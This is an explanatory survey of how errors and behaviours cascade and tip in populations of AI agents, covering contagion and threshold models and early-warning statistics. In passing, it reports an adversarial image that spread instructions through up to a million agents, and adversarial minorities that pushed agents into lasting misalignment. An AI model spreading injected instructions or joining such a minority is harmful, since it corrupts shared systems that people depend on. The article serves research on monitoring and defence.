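# Tipping points, cascades and early-warning signals in multi-agent AI systems

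## What tipping points, cascades and early-warning signals are

A tipping point is a threshold past which self-reinforcing feedback carries a system to a different, lasting state. In a cascade, a change or failure in one part of a system causes changes in other parts, which cause more. An early-warning signal is a measurable change that tends to appear before a tipping point. Scientists developed these ideas to study lakes, ice sheets, epidemics, magnets and banks, and AI researchers now apply them to groups of AI agents. An agent here is an AI model, usually a large language model, that takes actions and reads the results, including other agents' output.

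Suppose ten agents buy stock for a shop and keep a shared record of suppliers' prices. One of them misreads an invoice and enters $40 instead of $14. Every agent that later reads the entry either checks the invoice and corrects the figure, or copies it into a new entry. How far the error spreads depends on how often agents copy it rather than correct it. If each wrong entry leads to half a new one on average, the expected total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or two wrong entries, and the error stops spreading. If each leads to one and a half new ones, the expected total reaches about eight after three rounds of copying, and the error soon reaches every agent.

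### Stable states, thresholds and the way back

A stable state is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance. The accurate price record is one, as long as corrections outpace copies. Feedback is the loop through which a change comes back to act on itself: it is negative when it shrinks the change (a reader fixes the entry) and positive, or self-reinforcing, when it enlarges it (a reader repeats the entry). Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (2026), put the balance in one line:

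Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t)

Here Δx is the size of the disturbance, and g, the loop gain, is the factor by which one trip around the loop multiplies it. The disturbance dies away if g is below 1 and grows on its own if g is above 1, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the system squeals. In the price example, g was 0.5 and then 1.5. The equation describes only the early stage, because growth slows once most agents hold the wrong figure.

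If the agents settle disagreements by adopting the figure that most of ten entries show, a record with four wrong entries drifts back to $14, but one with six drifts to $40 and stays there. The team therefore has two stable states. The starting points that lead to a stable state form its basin of attraction, and the boundary between the two basins here is at five wrong entries.

"Threshold" can mean this boundary or the value of some outside condition, such as how often the agents open invoices, at which a stable state disappears. Usually several conditions matter at once. In an example from Abrams and colleagues, the Amazon rainforest may survive the loss of half its trees under one combination of temperature, rainfall and fire, but may collapse after losing a fifth under another. A single critical number, for a forest or for a population of agents, therefore applies to one set of background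 conditions.

Hysteresis means that a system that has tipped does not recover until conditions are reversed past the point at which it tipped. When fertiliser run-off has turned a shallow lake murky, the run-off must fall far below the level at which the lake turned before the water clears, because dead algae have enriched the mud and the plants that held the sediment in place are gone. The price record can behave in the same way. Deleting the original $40 entry does not fix the record once eight copies support one another, and an agent that checks one entry against the rest will now "correct" the right figure to the wrong one.

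### What counts as tipping

Abrams and colleagues wrote their synthesis partly to answer critics who find the term "tipping point" vague. They require three properties: self-reinforcing feedback with a gain of at least 1, threshold behaviour (a small further change in conditions produces a large shift), and persistence (the system does not return by itself when the push ends). They do not require speed, so an ice sheet that takes thousands of years to collapse can tip, and something that grows very fast may not.

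On their account, smartphone adoption had self-reinforcing feedback and lock-in but no sharp threshold, and gradual climate warming lacks the feedback. The test leaves room for judgement. The same synthesis counts the spread of electric cars as tipping because its adoption curve is S-shaped, though smartphone adoption followed an S-shaped curve too. Abrams and colleagues prefer to grade systems by how strongly they show each property rather than classify them as tipping or not. They rate thresholds as weakest in social systems, where people can see a change coming and act on it. AI agents may be more like social systems than lakes in this respect, because they read and respond to reports about their own group.

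The "flash crash", the best-known feedback loop among automated agents, shows why the definition of a tipping point should include persistence. On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, with trading volume almost eight times that of the same period the day before. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats the crash as a warning for AI, but notes that later studies found that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to it without causing it. The crash was a cascade, but prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon and the market did not settle into a new state. Plenty of failures among AI agents will also be cascades without tipping points, and they can still do damage.

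### Four routes to an abrupt change

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can leave a stable state. It describes the system as dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)), where x is the system's state and λ is an outside condition that may vary over time. Social science adds a fourth way, through a committed minority.

*A slowly changing condition* can cause tipping when λ reaches a value, called a bifurcation, at which the stable state vanishes or stops being stable. In a classic model of Atlantic circulation, fresh water added to the ocean gradually weakens the current's self-sustaining loop until the "on" state no longer exists. In the buying team, a manager might trim the budget for checking invoices month by month. Errors linger a little longer after each cut, but nothing else looks different until errors are copied faster than they are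 corrected.

*A random shock* can push the system over the edge of its basin even though the condition hasn't changed and the stable state is still stable. For example, six agents might happen to misread the same invoice on the same afternoon. Noise also plays a part in a slow approach to a tipping point, but *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that the transition would then happen anyway, and noise only makes it happen sooner.

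A system can tip because *a condition changes too fast*. The stable state exists throughout, but it moves, and the system cannot keep up. In a simple one-dimensional model from Ashwin and colleagues, the system closes the gap to its stable state at rate k while that state moves at speed r, so the system ends up trailing by r/k. It tips if the lag exceeds a fixed distance R, the tipping radius. Suppose suppliers' price changes make r entries in the record stale each hour, and the agents clear stale entries at a rate of half the backlog per hour, so k = 0.5. Suppose also that the agents stop trusting the record and copy one another's guesses once more than five entries are stale, so R = 5. At two changes an hour, the backlog settles at four entries. At three, it grows towards six and the team tips when it passes five, though the team could have absorbed the same changes over a longer period.

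A *committed minority* is a group of agents that hold to a position whatever the others do. Suppose that in a group of ten, each ordinary agent adopts $40 once four colleagues show it. Three agents that insist on $40 change nobody's entry, but four convert the other six. The critical mass, the smallest committed share that can overturn what the rest have settled on, is then four in ten. The idea comes from threshold models that Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter published in the 1970s. For AI agents, *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in financial agent populations, cites work by De Marzo and colleagues in which adversarial minorities pushed communicating agents into lasting misalignment, meaning behaviour their designers did not intend. Mathematically, the committed share is another condition that can pass a bifurcation. This route differs from the others because the pressure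 comes from inside the population, may be deliberate, and does not let up.

Real cases mix the routes. A slow decline can shrink a basin until an ordinary shock is enough.

Whether any warning can be expected depends on how the system tips. A system that slowly approaches a bifurcation takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and most early-warning signals are attempts to detect it. A random shock can tip a system without this slow approach. Abrams and colleagues write that neither shocks nor overly fast change produces the slowing. For shocks, *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes the usefulness of the standard signals as debated.

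Tipping caused by over-fast change can give some warning. In a simple model, *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) found that the two usual measures, variance and the similarity of successive measurements, do rise, but only some time after the resting state has moved fastest. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) found that in its models the usual measures rose both in runs that tipped and in runs that did not. The paper's own indicator separated the two groups better. That indicator uses the history of the changing condition as well as the system's behaviour, so whoever runs it has to know which condition is changing and record it.

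Whether a committed minority produces early-warning signals presumably depends on how quickly it forms. A minority that grows one agent at a time resembles a slow change and might leave traces, but if an attacker adds forty agents overnight, a monitor has no gradual build-up to measure.

This is a reason to be cautious about applying methods from ecology to AI. Nutrients mostly build up in lakes over years, but software changes in steps. When a provider replaces a model, every agent that runs on it behaves differently the next day.

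### The systems in question

The simplest multi-agent system is a fixed workflow, in which a few agents pass work down a line. It has a feedback loop only if later agents send work back to earlier ones, but errors can accumulate without one. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how well the same model could answer factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The decline was steady, with no loop and no threshold, though the figures are weak evidence about current models.

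A team with a shared record, like the ten buyers, has the loop built in, since each agent reads what its own output has led others to write. Open populations are more loosely connected, with agents that belong to many owners and meet on common platforms. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda of a 2026 funding call, describes most current deployments as teams under a single owner, with many-owner ecosystems only beginning to emerge. In a market, agents can influence one another without reading each other's words, because each agent's trades move the price and the others respond to it.

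These settings call for different theory. *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*, a teaching unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests game theory for a few agents with a lot at stake in each encounter, and complex systems science, which includes the study of tipping points, for very many encounters that may each matter little. By that rule, the concept of a tipping point fits a three-agent workflow poorly and an open population or a market better.

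The pattern of contact matters as well as the number of agents. An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. In a line of ten agents, most have a degree of two. If all ten read a shared record, each has a degree of nine and the team is a well-mixed population, meaning any agent may interact with any other. A hub is an agent with far more links than most, such as a coordinator that hands out tasks to hundreds of workers. Both mistakes and corrections made at a hub reach many agents at once.

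A monoculture is a population whose agents run on the same model or data and so tend to fail together. Suppose each of ten agents misses a bad entry one time in five. All ten miss the same entry about once in ten million times if their lapses are independent, but one time in five if they are copies that overlook the same things. Real copies fall somewhere between, because their instructions differ and their output is partly random. Independent errors tend to cancel out, which is much of the reason a large group stays inside its basin. A monoculture loses that protection, so big random shocks are no longer rare. Hammond and colleagues describe the same problem in network terms, where a handful of models that power most agents are the hubs, however varied the agents look from outside.

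### Where the concern was set out for AI

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025 with more than forty contributors, is the fullest early statement. Two of its seven risk factors concern tipping and cascades. Under "network effects", Hammond and colleagues expect networks to become faster, more densely connected and, because software is easy to copy, larger as AI replaces people in them. They discuss how errors spread and how links change as agents come to prefer dealing with other agents. They also cite an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one doctored image set off instructions that spread through up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, twenty steps are enough to reach a million.

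"Destabilising dynamics" covers feedback loops, cycles, chaos and phase transitions, a physics term for abrupt shifts in a whole system's behaviour. The support for this category was mostly mathematical. Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that research had mainly studied simple learning programs in small, abstract games, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the time.

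*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one superintelligent system causes sudden ruin, with an "accumulative" one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, economic upheaval and lost trust, wear down society's ability to recover, until a trigger it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. In the terms used above, the disruptions slowly shrink the basin until a shock can push society out of it.

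Kasirzadeh supports this with an imagined scenario set in 2040, in which a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents and already weakened markets and governments fail in turn. To the objection that such a process is too complex to track, Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is a reason to build monitoring that can detect thresholds and early-warning signals. Such monitoring is possible only if someone knows what to measure, but Kasirzadeh leaves the setting of thresholds to other work and lists the identification of warning signals as an open question.

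On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a funding call that covers those questions. The call is worth up to $10 million and was launched with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency ARIA, with support from Google.org. Applications closed on 8 August, with awards due in the autumn. Under "the science of agent networks", one of four priority areas, Schmidt Sciences asks for ways to test how easily failures cascade, and for models that predict how volatility varies with a population's size, diversity and pattern of links. It is particularly interested in the possibility of phase transitions. Google DeepMind's announcement says that new collective behaviours can emerge suddenly, and that "we lack the tools to predict, measure and monitor these transitions."

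## The mathematics of cascades on networks

Epidemiologists and sociologists developed separate theories of how a small change spreads because they started from different ideas of how one individual affects another. In simple contagion, as with flu, one exposure can be enough, and each further exposure is another chance to catch it. In threshold contagion, an individual changes only once a certain number or fraction of its neighbours have changed. An agent that copies a price from whatever entry it opens is exposed to simple contagion, while one that goes along with the majority follows a threshold rule. Extra links help simple contagion spread but can stop a threshold cascade.

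### Simple contagion: when a small seed grows

Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*, derived a general test for simple contagion while studying computer viruses. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, applied the same derivation to errors among language-model agents, and their version is the easier one to follow. Time runs in rounds. In each round, an agent that holds an error passes it along each of its links with probability b and drops it with probability d, the recovery rate. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the error in round t. Contact j then passes it to i with probability b × sⱼ(t), and multiplying the terms 1 − b × sⱼ(t) for all of i's contacts gives the probability that i escapes every one of them. So

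sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − d) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ(1 − b × sⱼ(t))]

where Π stands for that multiplication. The part before the plus sign is the chance that i already held the error and kept it. The rest is the chance that i was free of it and picked it up.

Early in a cascade, every s is close to zero. The product of two small probabilities is too small to matter, so 1 − sᵢ(t) is nearly 1, and the square bracket is nearly b times the sum of the contacts' probabilities. (For five contacts at 1% each and b = 0.1, the exact figure is 0.499% and the approximation 0.5%.) That leaves a linear rule for the whole team:

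s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − d)I + bA] s(t)

Here s lists all the agents' probabilities. A is the connection matrix, a table with a row and a column for each agent and a 1 wherever the row's agent reads the column's agent. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. In the long run, each round multiplies the error by 1 − d + bρ, where ρ is the spectral radius of A. A small seed therefore grows if bρ exceeds d. The growth factor is the loop gain of the previous section, calculated for a whole network.

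The spectral radius, ρ, is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. It is the rate at which messages multiply if every agent forwards everything it receives to all its contacts. When six agents all read one another, one message becomes five, then 25, so ρ is 5. In a ring, each agent has two contacts, so ρ is 2. In a two-way star, five workers exchange messages only with a coordinator. A message that leaves the coordinator becomes five, and each worker then sends one back. Messages therefore multiply by five every two steps, so the rate per step is √5, or about 2.24.

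Suppose that six buying agents pass on the $40 error with b = 0.1 and drop it with d = 0.4.

| Who reads whom | Spectral radius ρ | Ratio bρ/d | Growth per round | A small seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everyone | 5 | 1.25 | × 1.10 | grows |
| Two-way star | 2.24 | 0.56 | × 0.82 | dies out |
| Ring | 2 | 0.50 | × 0.80 | dies out |

When all agents have the same degree, the ratio is the reproduction number, the average number of further agents that one affected agent affects early in a cascade. An agent holds the error for 1/d rounds on average, here 2.5, and in each round passes it to a number of others equal to b times its degree, which gives 1.25 in total for an agent with five contacts. In the star, the coordinator also passes the error on 1.25 times, but each worker does so only 0.25 times, and the ratio of 0.56 is the geometric mean of the two. At these rates, a star needs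 more than 16 workers before an error can sustain itself by passing back and forth between them and the coordinator. In a ring, an error can't sustain itself at any size, because ρ stays at 2 however many agents join.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that the spectral radius cannot exceed the largest degree in the network. On two-way networks it is also never below the mean degree, and hubs raise it. Chakrabarti and colleagues studied a map of 11,461 internet systems with a mean degree just under 6 and a spectral radius of 75, where an infection can persist at about a thirteenth of the strength that the mean degree would suggest. In their simulations on this and five other networks, which started with every node infected, the infection died out where the ratio was below 1 and survived where it was above 1. An alternative formula that used only the nodes' degrees worked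 well on random networks, but for a star network, in which one hub is linked to 10,000 other nodes, it puts the threshold at a fiftieth of the correct value.

### What the spectral test misses

The sharp threshold comes from mean-field theory, which replaces what an agent's particular neighbours do with their average behaviour. *Virus Spread in Networks* (Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij, 2009) compares this approximation with the exact random process. In the exact process, every error in a finite team eventually dies out, even above the threshold, because once no agent holds the error, none can copy it. In a large, densely linked network, though, this can take so long that the error looks permanent. Mean-field theory also overstates the spread because it treats neighbours' states as independent. An agent that holds an error tends to have neighbours that already hold it, so some of its attempts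 to pass it on have no effect.

In this model, a ratio below 1 is therefore fairly reliable evidence of safety, but a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of danger, especially in a small team. Among the six agents that all read one another, an error that starts in one agent has a 24% chance of disappearing in the first round. Even in the mean-field equation, growth levels off when about one agent in six holds the error.

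A low ratio is also less reassuring when links run only one way, because the proof by Chakrabarti and colleagues assumes two-way links. Many AI teams pass work in one direction. In a pipeline of six agents, each writing for the next, a message can be forwarded at most five times, so ρ and the ratio are both 0, whatever the value of b. Yet if each hand-over passes on an error with probability 0.9, an error by the first agent reaches the last 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The spectral radius is also 0 for a network in which a coordinator sends instructions to a hundred workers and reads nothing back, but one bad instruction could reach all of them in a single round. The test shows whether errors can sustain themselves by going round a loop. For a one-way workflow, the relevant measure is the probability that an error gets from one end to the other.

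### How many agents an outbreak reaches

The spectral test concerns the start of a cascade. How far it spreads depends on whether an agent that has dropped an error can pick it up again.

Suppose that it can't, because a buyer that has checked the invoice is immune from then on. Take a large, well-mixed population. Let R be the reproduction number and z the fraction of agents that the error has reached by the time the outbreak ends. Each affected agent passes the error on R times, to recipients chosen at random, so the average agent is on the receiving end R × z times. If these events are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is e^(−Rz). The fraction that escapes is also 1 − z, which gives the final-size equation:

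1 − z = e^(−Rz)

If R is 1 or less, the only solution is z = 0. Above 1 there is another, which a computer finds by trial.

| Reproduction number R | Affected at some point, without reinfection | Affected at any one time, with reinfection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |

The right-hand column comes from the model that the spectral test describes, in which agents can recover and then adopt the error again. In a well-mixed population, the share of agents holding the error settles at 1 − 1/R, a result that Chakrabarti and colleagues take from Kephart and White's earlier work on computer viruses. The two columns measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. At R = 2, an outbreak without reinfection reaches four agents in five and then ends. With reinfection, the outbreak continues, with half the agents holding the error at any moment, and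 over time nearly every agent will have held it. Which model suits an AI agent depends on what the agent retains between tasks. An agent that writes "checked against the invoice" in its notes is close to immune, but one that starts every task with a blank context and rereads the shared record can be misled again.

These figures describe only outbreaks that spread widely, and many don't. In the simplest version of the model without reinfection, an outbreak that starts from a single seed at R = 1.1 dies out early 82% of the time.

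*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) argues that, with or without reinfection, the shape of the network affects the threshold only through the spectral radius. That can only be an approximation. A star with one coordinator and five workers has a spectral radius of √5 because errors can return to the coordinator, but a coordinator that is immune after its first infection can't be reinfected by them.

### Threshold contagion: when one contact is not enough

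Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, describes a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot unprompted, one will join once one other person is rioting, one needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone in this crowd ends up rioting. But if a second person who needs two others replaces the person who needs one, only the first person riots, even though the two crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

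In general, r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r is the fraction of the crowd that is rioting and F(x) is the fraction of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Granovetter then tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25 people. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly all 100 did when it was just over. The average threshold was the same in both crowds, so agents' average readiness to copy one another may be a poor guide to what the group will do.

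Random variation in who turns up has similar effects. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, and calculated that just over half of these crowds would produce one rioter or none. The other crowds, drawn from the same city, could behave quite differently.

Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people always follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) instead gave each person a probability of acting that rises steeply around the threshold rather than jumping from 0 to 1. At one setting, where people departed from the strict rule about 3% of the time on average, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because someone who joined early could fill a gap in the thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the riot. Randomness could also start a riot in a crowd with no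 instigator. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so AI agents are probably closer to the people in this model than to those in Granovetter's.

### Watts's cascade condition

In Granovetter's basic model, everyone watches the whole crowd. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave each agent its own contacts and had it change permanently once a fraction φ of them had changed. Suppose the seed is one agent in a large network with relatively few links. At first, no agent near the seed has more than one changed contact, so the seed can convert only agents for which one is enough. Watts calls these agents, which have at most 1/φ contacts, vulnerable. If φ is 1/4, only agents with four or fewer contacts are vulnerable.

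For a cascade to become large, vulnerable agents must form a connected cluster that runs through the whole network. A link chosen at random leads to an agent of degree k with probability k × pₖ / c, where pₖ is the share of agents with that degree and c is the mean degree. If the agent is vulnerable, the change can leave by its k − 1 other links. Adding up over all degrees gives the cascade condition:

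Σₖ k(k − 1) vₖ pₖ > c

where vₖ is the probability that an agent of degree k is vulnerable. Dividing the left side by c gives a reproduction number for the early cascade, which has to exceed 1. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) arrives at the same condition by linearising around the state in which nobody has changed, as in the derivation for simple contagion.

Take a random network, in which every pair of agents is equally likely to have a link, and let φ be 1/4. With a mean degree of 2, the shares of agents with two, three and four contacts are 0.2707, 0.1804 and 0.0902. The sum is 2 × 0.2707 + 6 × 0.1804 + 12 × 0.0902 = 2.71, and dividing by 2 gives 1.35, so one agent can set off a large cascade. With a mean degree of 5, the shares are 0.0842, 0.1404 and 0.1755. The sum is 3.12, and dividing by 5 gives 0.62, so a cascade from one agent dies out. The same calculation for other thresholds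 gives:

| Fraction of contacts needed | Reproduction number at mean degree 2 | Reproduction number at mean degree 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| 1/3 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

Extra links give a change more paths to spread along, but they also make each contact a smaller fraction of what an agent sees. On a random network with a mean degree below 1, the agents form small separate groups and no change travels far. With too many links, almost every agent has enough unchanged contacts to outweigh one that has changed. Large cascades from a small seed happen only between these extremes. Simple contagion has no such upper limit on links. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the two for networks in which degrees are similar. An infection spreads if its strength is above 1 divided by the mean degree, but a threshold cascade requires the threshold φ to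 be below that value.

Large cascades are harder to predict near the upper limit than near the lower one. Near the lower limit, Watts's simulations produced cascades of all sizes, so an observer would probably see some medium-sized ones before a very large one. Near the upper limit, almost every cascade was tiny, but in one of 1,000 trials nearly the whole network changed, after a shock that looked like all the others. Once a large cascade is under way, even agents with many contacts see several of them change, and then change too. The cascade therefore reaches nearly every agent connected to the seed, directly or through others. Watts's equation for the size of that connected part is the final-size equation with mean degree in place of R, which gives 80% of agents at a mean degree of 2 and 99% at 5. Adding links can thus make large cascades less frequent but more complete.

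### Hubs and diversity

Hubs make outbreaks easier in simple contagion, but they are hard to convert under a threshold rule. If φ is 1/4, a coordinator with 20 contacts doesn't change until five of them have. Watts found that networks with a few large hubs and many sparsely linked agents were less prone to cascades from randomly placed seeds than more even networks with the same mean degree. A hub is still a good place to start a cascade. When the vulnerable cluster is small, a seed's chance of setting off a large cascade is roughly proportional to its degree, so a hub with 50 contacts is about ten times as likely to do so as an agent with five.

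Differences in threshold widen the range of networks in which cascades occur, whereas differences in degree narrow it. An agent with a low threshold can be easily swayed even if it has many contacts, so it may pass a change further than an agent that is easily swayed because it has few. By this reasoning, a monoculture whose agents share a high threshold could be safer against one small seed than a mixed population with the same average threshold. It would lose that advantage if all the copies misread the same invoice, because the seed would then be large. Watts's condition doesn't cover large seeds, including committed minorities, because agents near them may have several changed contacts from the start.

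### Assumptions that an AI agent may break

In simple contagion, each contact is an independent attempt. With b = 0.1, an agent that reads five colleagues with the same error has a 41% chance of adopting it in that round. If the five attempts succeed or fail together, perhaps because all five colleagues copied one entry in the same words, the chance is 10%. If the agent takes agreement among five colleagues as confirmation, the chance could be far above 41%, and a threshold model would fit better.

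The equations also use *fixed probabilities*. Replacing each 1 in the connection matrix with that link's own probability, and comparing the new matrix's spectral radius with d, is an easy way to allow for an agent that accepts a coordinator's claims more often than a colleague's. Probabilities that depend on a message's content are harder to include. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that agents' responses varied with both the content of a post and the number of contacts, so neither a single b nor a single φ would describe them. Xie and colleagues combine forgetting, self-correction and outside checks into a single recovery term, d, and for some of their teams the best-fitting d was zero, which leaves the ratio bρ/d undefined.

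The models have no memory beyond an agent's current state, but a language-model agent often has its own earlier output in its context. An agent that has wrongly written $40 in three reports may keep repeating the figure, so recovery becomes less likely the longer the error lasts. A note about a past correction would have the opposite effect. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents no record of earlier decisions, so the close match they report between theory and simulation does not test this assumption.

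Finally, the equations assume that a message stays the same as it spreads, but agents paraphrase. "$40" can become "this supplier has nearly tripled its prices" and then "find another supplier", and that last instruction is harder to check against an invoice. Xie and colleagues note that these shifts in meaning make errors difficult to trace. They count an agent as affected if its output relies on the false claim, even if it never repeats the words. Someone who searched the team's messages only for "$40" would underestimate b, and might conclude that the error was dying out while the agents were already changing supplier.

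## How early-warning signals work and how well they have predicted

Early-warning signals rely on critical slowing down, which alters the statistics of ordinary measurements. An observer can therefore use them without knowing how readily a change spreads, how fast it fades or who is linked to whom, all of which the cascade equations require. Most of the research on these signals, and most of the evidence on whether they predict anything, comes from ecology and climate science.

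### From slow recovery to two signals

Let x be a system's distance from its resting state, such as the amount by which a lake's algae exceed or fall short of their usual level. Left alone, the system returns to rest at rate r, closing a fraction r × dt of the gap in each short time dt. Meanwhile, random disturbances of strength σ keep pushing it away:

dx = −r x dt + σ dW

Here dW is a fresh random push with mean 0 and variance dt.

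*Variance* is the average squared distance from rest. In a short time dt, the return multiplies x by 1 − r dt, and so multiplies x² by almost exactly 1 − 2r dt. That takes 2rV dt off the variance V, while the pushes add σ² dt. The variance settles where the two amounts are equal:

V = σ² / 2r

*Lag-1 autocorrelation* is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. After one unit of time, a fraction e^(−r) of any disturbance remains, and the pushes that arrive in the meantime are independent of the original disturbance. With one measurement per unit of time, the autocorrelation is therefore e^(−r).

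If r falls from 1 to 0.1, a disturbance takes 7 units of time to halve instead of 0.7. The variance rises tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ², and the autocorrelation between measurements one unit of time apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90. As r approaches zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1. The autocorrelation also depends on the interval Δ between measurements, because it equals e^(−rΔ). For this reason, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, treat r as the more basic measure of stability. An experimenter can also measure r directly by disturbing the system slightly and timing its return.

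How early the signals appear depends on how r falls. Most of this theory assumes a saddle-node bifurcation, a type of tipping point in which a stable state meets the edge of its basin and both vanish. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) uses the simplest model of one, in which r is twice the square root of the distance between the changing condition and its critical value. Most of the slowing therefore comes late. The condition has moved three-quarters of the way to its critical value when r reaches half its initial value, and 99% of the way when r reaches a tenth.

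Measurement error delays the warning further. With 50 measurements, the standard error of the autocorrelation ρ is about √((1 − ρ²)/50). For the variance V, *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks* (Bandara, Yu and Masuda, 2026) gives a textbook formula equivalent to a standard error of V × √(2/(n − 1)), which is 20% of V for 50 independent measurements. But successive measurements of a slow system are strongly correlated, so n has to be the effective number of independent measurements. For this process, that number is 50 × (1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²), which is 38 when r is 1 but only five when r is 0.1.

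| Return rate r | Distance to the tipping point already covered | Variance (σ = 1) | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.5 ± 0.1 | 0.37 ± 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 0.61 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 96% | 2.5 ± 1.2 | 0.82 ± 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 5.0 ± 3.5 | 0.90 ± 0.06 |

Each ± figure is one standard error. An observer who compares 50 early measurements with 50 late ones would usually notice the fall in r from 1 to 0.1, at least from the autocorrelation. They could easily miss a fall to 0.5, because the autocorrelation rises by only 0.24 and the error in that difference is about 0.17. Short records also tend to understate both measures when recovery is slow, because they cover only a few of the system's swings.

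Researchers usually compute the two measures in a window that slides or grows along the record, then measure the trend with Kendall's τ. This statistic is 1 if the later value is higher in every pair of values, −1 if it is always lower, and about 0 if there is no trend.

### Reading many parts at once

A system may collapse before anyone can take fifty measurements in sequence. Measuring many parts of the system once and comparing them is faster. These parts, or nodes, might be patches of vegetation, interacting species or towns in an epidemic. When nodes recover more slowly, random disturbances push them further from equilibrium, so measurements taken at the same time should vary more between nodes.

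That reasoning works in a uniform landscape, where every patch has the same resting state. On an uneven network, a well-connected node may rest at a different level from a poorly connected one even when no tipping point is near. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that the expected variance across nodes is a sum of two parts:

variance across nodes = variance of the resting states + variance from fluctuations

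The fluctuation part contains the same 1/2r as before and can grow without limit. The resting-state part stays finite, but it can rise or fall as the system approaches a tipping point, depending on the network and on which condition is changing.

Suppose three nodes have resting states of 2, 4 and 6, which have a variance of 4, and fluctuations add another 0.1. The links between the nodes then weaken, which draws the resting states together to 3, 4 and 5 and reduces their variance to 1. Meanwhile, the variance from fluctuations rises tenfold, to 1. Total variance falls from 4.1 to 2, so an observer watching for a rise would conclude that the system had become safer.

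Bandara and colleagues correct for this by subtracting each node's baseline, its average level far from the tipping point, before they calculate the variance. In the example, the measure then starts at 0.1. Later, the resting states differ from their baselines by +1, 0 and −1. These differences have a variance of 1, and the fluctuations bring the total to 2. The signal now rises, as it should, but half of its final value comes from the shift in resting states rather than from slower recovery.

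They tested the correction on 40 networks, using models of epidemics, gene regulation, species that help one another and units that switch between two states. Changing different conditions in different directions gave ten scenarios. The corrected variance steepened significantly before the tipping point in at least 85% of networks in eight scenarios, and in 60% of networks in the worst scenario. Without the correction, the variance did so in at most 20% of networks when the change was a weakening of links. In every scenario, one corrected snapshot did better than the variance of 200 measurements from a single node.

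These results are good, but they have two limitations. An observer who starts monitoring late has no baseline from safer times. Also, every scenario ended in a tipping point, so the success rates don't show how often the corrected signal would rise in a network that was changing without approaching one.

Masuda's theory also shows that comparing nodes at a single moment can miss growing fluctuations. The fluctuation part is proportional to (1 − u)/2r, where u runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the slowest-recovering pattern moves the nodes. If all nodes drift up and down together, u is 1 and the fluctuations don't appear as differences between nodes, so only measurements over time can reveal them. Other statistics that ecologists have taken from snapshots work less well. Skewness, which measures how lopsided the spread of values is, becomes as likely to be positive as negative close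 to the tipping point, so neither direction can serve as the warning.

Monitoring every node may be impractical. Bandara and colleagues found that monitoring about 20% of nodes gave nearly the same performance as monitoring all of them, and that choosing nodes at random worked about as well as any of their selection rules. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, simulated oscillators that synchronize as the links between them strengthen. They used nine networks of 43 to 217 nodes and monitored only three to five nodes in each. On two measures of success, this came close to monitoring the whole network. With so few nodes, however, the choice mattered. The best set consisted of the nodes whose behaviour stood out when the system was already near the transition, and finding them required observing every node at least once.

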